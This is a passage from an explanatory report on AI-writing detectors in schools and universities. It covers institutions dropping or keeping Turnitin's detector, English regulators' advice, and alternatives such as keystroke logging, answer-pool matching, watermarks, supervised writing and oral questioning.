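The evidence for other harms comes from individual cases. The Australian nursing student may have missed out on a job because her results were missing, but she can't know why employers turned her down. A nursing student in Hong Kong who insisted that a project was his own work lost his appeal and had to retake the course, according to The Young Reporter's *AI detection tools spark false plagiarism fears among university students*. Students from abroad can also lose their visas. Yang lost his because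 he was expelled, according to Racket's *Did this student cheat or does the U have a weird vendetta* (2025), which cites a local television station. The courts let the finding against Yang stand, so his case is not an established false accusation, but an innocent student from abroad who was expelled would face the same loss.

Fear of an accusation may also change how students write. In *AI Accusations in School Are Rising, And Students Need a Fair Process* (2026), LLF National Law Firm, which sells its services to accused students, summarises a college newspaper's report that some students were afraid to submit strong writing in case it looked suspicious. This is weak evidence and doesn't show how common the fear is. Simplifying an essay is also a poor way to avoid being flagged by some detectors, since simpler vocabulary made the older ones in the Stanford experiment far more likely to flag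 a student's work.

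## What can schools use instead of, or alongside, a detector?

Some universities have stopped using AI detectors, while many others still pay for them. Those that stop need another way to find out whether students can do the work, and those that keep a detector need evidence besides its score.

### Universities that have dropped detectors

Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023, months after its release. According to Token Runner's *Detectors Out* (2026), which collects universities' statements on AI detectors, Vanderbilt estimated that the tool could have wrongly flagged around 750 of the 75,000 papers its students submitted in 2022, a false positive rate of 1%. Vanderbilt calculated this figure rather than counting actual mistakes, but treating the papers as honest was reasonable because students wrote nearly all of them before ChatGPT existed.

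Washington State University cancelled its contract for the same detector in February 2026. In one term the detector had checked nearly 150,000 assignments, and the university estimated that it had wrongly flagged almost 1,500 of them, again assuming a rate of 1%. This figure is probably too high, because a detector can wrongly flag only work that students wrote themselves. If AI had written a fifth of the assignments, the estimate would be 1,200.

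The university's own hearing records are better evidence. From 2023 to 2025, its hearing boards found the student "not responsible" in a third of the AI cases they heard, because the detector's result was the only evidence. Some of those students may have used AI, but the boards could not establish that they had.

In Washington State University's *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection* (2026), a memo to teaching staff, the university lists six others that had banned the software in misconduct cases, including Berkeley and Michigan State. Aformeziem names several more. Universities don't always leave because of accuracy:

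| Institution | Decision | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| University of Waterloo, Canada | Dropped Turnitin's AI detector, September 2025 | Unreliability and the risk of wrongful accusations |
| Kelley School of Business, Indiana University | Approves no AI detectors | "Highly unreliable" |
| Capilano University, Canada | Ended its whole Turnitin licence, April 2026 | Budget, privacy, equity and effectiveness |
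| University of Southampton, England | Will leave Turnitin after the 2026–27 academic year | Possible use of students' work to train AI |

The last three rows come from Tom's Guide's *A major university just banned AI detectors*, Capilano University's *Turnitin access ends April 30th* (2026) and Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI* (2026). Turnitin denies Southampton's accusation.

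By October 2026 the news agency AFP had reported a trend away from AI detectors at US universities. *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (Chopra, 2026) also notes that chatbots have made large-scale cheating easier than ever. South African universities are divided. Of the nine that Mashabane (2026) heard from for *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools*, some had stopped using detectors, one had never started, and many said that a detector's result can't be conclusive evidence.

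### Universities that have kept them

Local News Matters reports that California State University, the largest public university system in the United States, paid an extra $163,000 for Turnitin's AI detector in 2025, bringing its Turnitin spending for the year to over $1.1 million. Undark (2025) reports that more than 16,000 institutions worldwide license Turnitin's software, though some use only its plagiarism checker.

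Aformeziem wrote in July 2026 that British universities had not followed Waterloo and the others in dropping detectors. *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy* (Moorhouse and Jia, 2026) reports that many institutions treat AI scores as evidence of misconduct, and that some may discipline students whose work scores above a set threshold. A fixed threshold is hard to defend because the score estimates how much of the text is AI-written, not how likely it is that the student broke a rule.

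### What the English regulators advise

The Office for Students, which regulates universities in England, published research on AI with the charity Advance HE on 11 November 2026. Between June and September, they spoke to more than 300 students and staff from over 120 institutions. The Office for Students' *Making AI work for students* (2026) warns that students can often complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard without showing the knowledge being tested. It adds that detectors don't identify AI use consistently, and that a university usually can't prove whether a student followed its rules.

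England's university regulator concludes that assessments designed to keep AI out will often be the most effective. Josh Fleming, its director of strategy, called for "far greater use of AI-free assessment", according to EconoTimes' *England Regulator Urges Universities to Make AI-Era Grades Reliable* (2026). The regulator can fine universities or suspend some of their public funding if they don't meet its requirements.

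The interviews don't show how common cheating is. Some students described classmates who finished assessed work in minutes and got marks similar to those of students who worked unaided, but these were students' impressions of each other. *Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026), an article about the research, cites a survey in which 94% of students used generative AI for assessed work. That figure doesn't separate permitted uses from cheating.

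Ofqual, which regulates school and vocational qualifications in England, takes a milder view of detectors. Its *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026) says exam boards may use them "as sources of evidence rather than as sole determinants". If a board can't find an effective way to protect an assessment from AI, it may need to remove or replace that assessment.

### Records of how a student wrote the essay

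A finished essay contains little information about how the student wrote it, but a computer can record the process. The most detailed method is keystroke logging:

1. While the student types, the software records every key press and deletion, with the time of each.
2. A program turns the record into measurements, such as the length of pauses before words and sentences, and the number of insertions and deletions.
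3. A classifier, trained on records of people composing and of people copying, estimates which of the two the student was doing.

Scott Crossley, the linguist who helped run the Kaggle competition, and colleagues compared how people type when composing their own text and when copying one. According to The Learning Agency, people who were composing paused more often before words and sentences, deleted more, and made more and longer insertions. People who were copying typed in more uninterrupted bursts and worked through the text from beginning to end.

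Suppose two students each hand in 500 words. One typed 700 words, deleted 200 and went back several times to change her introduction. The other typed 510 words in order and deleted only ten mistyped words. The second student's typing record looks much more like copying. If she had pasted the essay in, the record would show 500 words appearing at once.

A word processor's version history is a record of the same kind, though it doesn't usually include the timing of each key press. It can still show that a long essay appeared in a few minutes. Students working at home may already have a version history for their essays. Version history was the strongest evidence in the Hingham High School case.

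The accuracy of keystroke evidence is unclear. The Learning Agency says it is as accurate as analysing the text, and Hao writes that it can substantially improve detection, especially in supervised exams, but neither gives an error rate. Without a false positive rate, a school can't calculate how much a suspicious typing record should raise the odds that a student cheated.

Adding keystroke analysis to a text detector has an advantage over adding a second text detector. Keystroke analysis examines how the essay was typed rather than its wording, so it is less likely to make the same mistakes as the first detector, though this needs to be tested.

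### Who might look like a copyist?

Some honest students copy from their own drafts. A student who drafts by hand and then types up the result, or who writes in a notes app on her phone and pastes the text into the school's system, will produce a smooth record with few changes.

Typing aids cause similar problems. Predictive text fills in words that the student didn't type, and dictation software adds whole sentences. A student with a disability may depend on these tools, or may type with long pauses unrelated to composing. A school using keystroke evidence would have to test it on records from such students and let the students explain how they work.

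Recording how students type also raises privacy concerns. Hao cites ETS research in which typing rhythm reliably identified returning writers. An exam board can use this to check that the same person sat two tests, but it also makes the typing record biometric data, like a fingerprint. The record also keeps every sentence the student deleted before submitting the essay.

Companies that sell this evidence may have mixed motives. Grammarly offers teachers a tool that checks a document's version history for signs of AI misconduct. According to The Star's *Student cheating is becoming impossible to detect in an AI era* (2026), the same app lets students generate text, "humanise" it and replace phrases that might set off a detector.

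### Can software imitate the writing process?

The Learning Agency argues that keystroke evidence will outlast text detectors because the writing process is "something AI cannot replicate". Many Kaggle competitors expected AI programs to stop leaving clues in vocabulary and phrasing within a few years. In the agency's view, better language models will not change how people write.

A list of key presses and times doesn't show a school what the student was thinking, and software can generate such a list. *AI cheating tools are winning. Detection isn't the point* (Constantin, 2026) reports that "autotypers" are already among the tools that beat the systems meant to catch cheats. These programs enter a finished text into a document as if someone were typing it.

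A crude autotyper might type too evenly, and a classifier could learn to recognise it. Its makers could then add pauses, mistakes and revisions modelled on real typing records. Text detectors face the same problem with new language models and humanizers. Crossley's comparison also doesn't show how well a classifier would detect deliberate deception, because ordinary copying is different from copying by someone trying to look like an author.

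Goldbach similarly argues that a paraphrasing tool can't fake drafts because it produces only a finished product. But a student can ask a chatbot for a rough version, a list of criticisms and two revisions, and save each one on a different day. This takes more patience than pasting in an essay, so asking for drafts may still discourage casual cheating.

The Learning Agency's claim is more convincing for what it calls a "walled garden", a writing system that limits which websites and programs the student can reach, because an autotyper can't run on a locked exam computer. The student could still copy from a hidden phone, but their keystrokes might reveal it. The claim is wrong for work done at home, where most suspicious essays come from.

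### Comparing an essay with a pool of AI answers

An exam board that reuses its questions can check essays for direct overlap with AI answers. GPTCollider, the ETS tool described earlier, searches each candidate's essay for long passages that also appear in a pool of about 200 AI answers to the same question. Hao and a colleague have applied for a patent on it.

Hao's example is an exam question about whether beginners are more likely than experts to make important contributions to a field. Each time a chatbot answers such a question, it draws on the same probabilities, so some passages come up again and again. If a passage appears in a share r of the chatbot's answers, the chance that a pool of n answers contains it at least once is:

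1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

A pool of 200 answers has an 87% chance of including a passage that appears in 1% of answers. If the passage appears in only 0.1% of answers, the chance falls to 18%, and a pool of 1,000 would raise it to 63%.

A match is easier to discuss with a student than a detector's score, because both sides can read the two passages together. Matching can also catch an essay that is only partly AI-written. But candidates may share phrases for innocent reasons, such as repeating the wording of the question or a set text, or memorising sentences from the same preparation book. The board should therefore check how often essays from before ChatGPT match the pool. Hao reports "promising results" but no error rates.

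The method breaks down when students choose their own topics. Thirty students writing about 30 novels would need 30 pools. That might be affordable, since Clark and colleagues paid about $11 for 630 essays, or around $3.50 for a pool of 200. It is harder to guess what each student asked the chatbot to write. One might give it her class notes, and another might have it argue an unusual position in the style of her earlier essays. Their essays may share no long passage with any answer generated from the question alone.

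A teacher who sets one narrow question for the whole class is closer to the exam board's situation, and could read a few AI answers to it before marking. Even then, the same general argument in a student's essay would be weak evidence of AI use.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that an AI company puts into its model's output. Hao describes a common method, which makes the model slightly favour certain tokens (words or pieces of words). In one version:

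1. Before choosing each token, the program uses a secret key and the previous token to divide its vocabulary into a favoured half and an unfavoured half.
2. It raises the probability of the favoured tokens a little and then chooses as usual, so the text still reads naturally.
3. To check an essay, someone with the key recreates the divisions and counts how many tokens came from the favoured half.

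A person who doesn't have the key will choose a favoured token about half the time. In an essay of N tokens, the number of standard deviations above that level is:

z = (favoured tokens − N/2) ÷ √(N/4)

A human essay of 400 tokens should have about 200 favoured tokens, with a standard deviation of 10. If a watermarked essay of that length has 280, z is 8, far too high to be chance. In a one-sentence answer of 25 tokens, the same 70% share gives a z of only 2, and about one human text in 44 would score that high by chance.

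Rewording weakens the signal because the new words fall in the favoured half only about half the time. For the 400-token essay:

| Share of tokens replaced | Favoured tokens expected | z |
|---|---|---|
| None | 280 | 8 |
| A quarter | 260 | 6 |
| Half | 240 | 4 |
| Three-quarters | 220 | 2 |

Real rewording would do more damage than this, because each division depends on the previous token, so changing one word also spoils the check on the next. Having a second chatbot rewrite the essay may leave almost none of the pattern.

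An essay with no detectable watermark may still be AI-generated, because the student may have reworded the text or used a model that doesn't add one. Hao points out that watermarking needs AI companies to cooperate and can't be added to existing or open-source systems, so students will always have unmarked models to choose from.

A strong watermark is good evidence that a particular model produced the wording, and its false positive rate can be calculated in advance. It doesn't prove that the student cheated. If she wrote the essay herself and then asked a chatbot to correct the grammar and return the whole text, much of the returned wording could carry the watermark.

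### Writing under supervision

Teachers can avoid most of these problems by watching students write. Fortune (2025) reports that some American academics have given up take-home exams, returned to pen and paper, or moved homework into class time. Schools can do this more easily than universities because their students are already in class for most of the day. The Learning Agency points out that teachers can also help students while they write, which they can't do when students write at home.

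The English regulator's advice has revived interest in traditional exams. Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026) reports that the regulator has urged universities to consider closed-book tests. But a two-hour exam doesn't give students time to research a long essay, leave it for a week and restructure it. In a related example from Ofqual, removing internet access means that students' research skills can't be assessed.

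Rust (2026) argues in *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater* that universities can protect assessment without scrapping coursework. "Formative" work is practice that students learn from, rather than work that decides their grade. If an essay carries few or no marks, a student gains little by having a chatbot write it, though she may still do so to save time.

Hao recommends combining take-home essays with writing in class and checking whether the two are consistent. Some difference is normal, since most people write better with time to revise, and anxious students may do especially badly under supervision. A large gap is a good reason to talk to the student but doesn't prove that she cheated.

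Supervised assessment can also be unfair. Fleming and Harrison-Graves say it has to be accessible as well as secure, which may mean extra time or assistive software for some students. Schools need to check that software, since many writing aids now contain a language model.

### Asking students about their essays

In an oral defence, a teacher asks the student to explain her argument, her sources and the choices she made. A student who understands her essay can usually do this, while one who submitted a chatbot's essay without reading it will struggle. A student who studied the chatbot's essay carefully might also do well, so the conversation tests understanding more than authorship.

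A 15-minute conversation with each of 150 students takes 37.5 hours of staff time, or 75 hours if two examiners attend. McVitty (2026), in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector*, complains that universities are having to redesign their teaching without a roadmap or much money to invest.

Questioning a random sample of students about their essays would take less work than questioning everyone. If a teacher questions a random tenth of the class about each essay, a student who cheats on ten essays has a 65% chance of being questioned about at least one of them (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Random selection also avoids singling out students whose writing looks odd to a teacher or a detector.

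Goldbach objects that oral exams favour people who think quickly and speak comfortably over those who think slowly and write well. He gives no data and sells a competing product, but the concern is reasonable, particularly for second-language students and those with speech or anxiety disorders. Examiners could reduce the problem by giving students the questions in advance and marking only their understanding, not their fluency.

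### Changing the assignment

Some teachers try to set assignments that a chatbot can't do well. FE Week's *AI can pass almost all level 3 assessments, study finds* reports on a study of assessments at roughly the level of English school-leaving exams. In the study, 43 markers graded almost 1,000 scripts and flagged those they thought AI had written. The tasks most resistant to AI asked students to write for a particular audience, record their own observations or reflect on their practice at work.

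These tasks are harder for AI, but students can still use it to complete them. A student can describe her workplace to a chatbot and ask it to write a reflection, and newer models may do this better than those in the study. Ofqual also warns that very specific tasks may encourage other kinds of cheating.

The University of Bath has adopted what Fleming and Harrison-Graves call a "two lane model", in which every assessment must either take place in a closed, AI-free environment or assume that students will use AI. A detector has little use in either lane. It matters mainly when students write unsupervised under rules that limit AI, and Bath is trying to eliminate that kind of assessment.

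In the second lane, AI might do so much of the work that the mark no longer measures what the student knows. The Office for Students supports assignments that include AI, but says they need careful design to prevent this.

### Should schools ban detectors?

Hao argues for regulating detectors instead of banning them, just as society responds to car accidents with safety measures rather than a ban on cars. He wants institutions to agree on when staff may use a detector, explain the rules to students and look for other evidence before making a decision, so that individual teachers don't invent their own procedures. *The perfect storm*, a report on AI and assessment in higher education, supports the case for common rules by warning that students on the same course can face very different expectations from different tutors.

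The case for dropping detectors rests on more than their error rates. *AI Detection Tools in Higher Education* (2026) reports that a committee at Boise State University in Idaho found too little value in detectors to justify adopting them or using their results as evidence. If a flag can't decide a case without drafts or an interview, the school may as well start with those. Bowdoin College's *The Case Against AI Detectors* adds that scores can vary widely when the same text goes through a detector twice, and that detection creates distrust in the classroom. Its claim of bias relies on the 2023 Stanford experiment, which is poor evidence about current products.

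The best reply to the Boise State committee is that a detector helps a busy teacher decide which essays to check first. In the earlier example of 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI, a detector with a 1% false positive rate flagged 99 essays, and 90 of those flags were correct. Talking to those 99 students for 15 minutes each would take about 25 hours, while talking to everyone would take 250. A random sample of 99 would include only about ten of the AI essays. Without a detector, teachers may also go back to judging by instinct, and the English instructors in the ArguGPT experiment were wrong about a third of the time.

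That argument depends on students not hiding their use of AI. Karr and colleagues found that two leading detectors missed more than 96% of abstracts after a humanizer reworded them. If all 100 students who used AI also used a humanizer that worked as well on essays, the detector would flag about four of them, along with nine honest students, so most of its flags would be wrong. The random sample would still include about ten AI essays.

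Opponents can also answer the comparison with cars by pointing out that institutions often ignore the safety measures. Washington State's hearing boards received many cases in which a detector score was the only evidence, and Australian Catholic University had a similar problem. Moorhouse and Jia describe another harm: anxious students pay strangers to check their AI scores before handing in an essay.

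Bans on detectors have practical limits too. A university can cancel its licence, but a suspicious teacher can still paste an essay into a free website, which may be less accurate and may keep a copy of the student's work. Detectors are also used outside the classroom. Palmer describes how journalists revealed that a detector had flagged some published writing by the provost of Dartmouth College. He admitted using a language model to help write it, and resigned in October 2026, the day after a review committee criticised his conduct.

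When Washington State cancelled its detector mid-semester, staff complained about the short notice, according to WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*. If a school drops its detector before teachers have time to change their assignments, they will still suspect that some essays are AI-generated and have less help checking them.

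Hao's conditions are easiest to meet in a large exam, where the board knows the questions, supervises the candidates, can record their typing and has thousands of genuine essays for testing. An ordinary school has few of these advantages for homework. It can more easily have students do their graded writing in class. If it keeps a detector, it can limit its use of the result to deciding which students to talk to.
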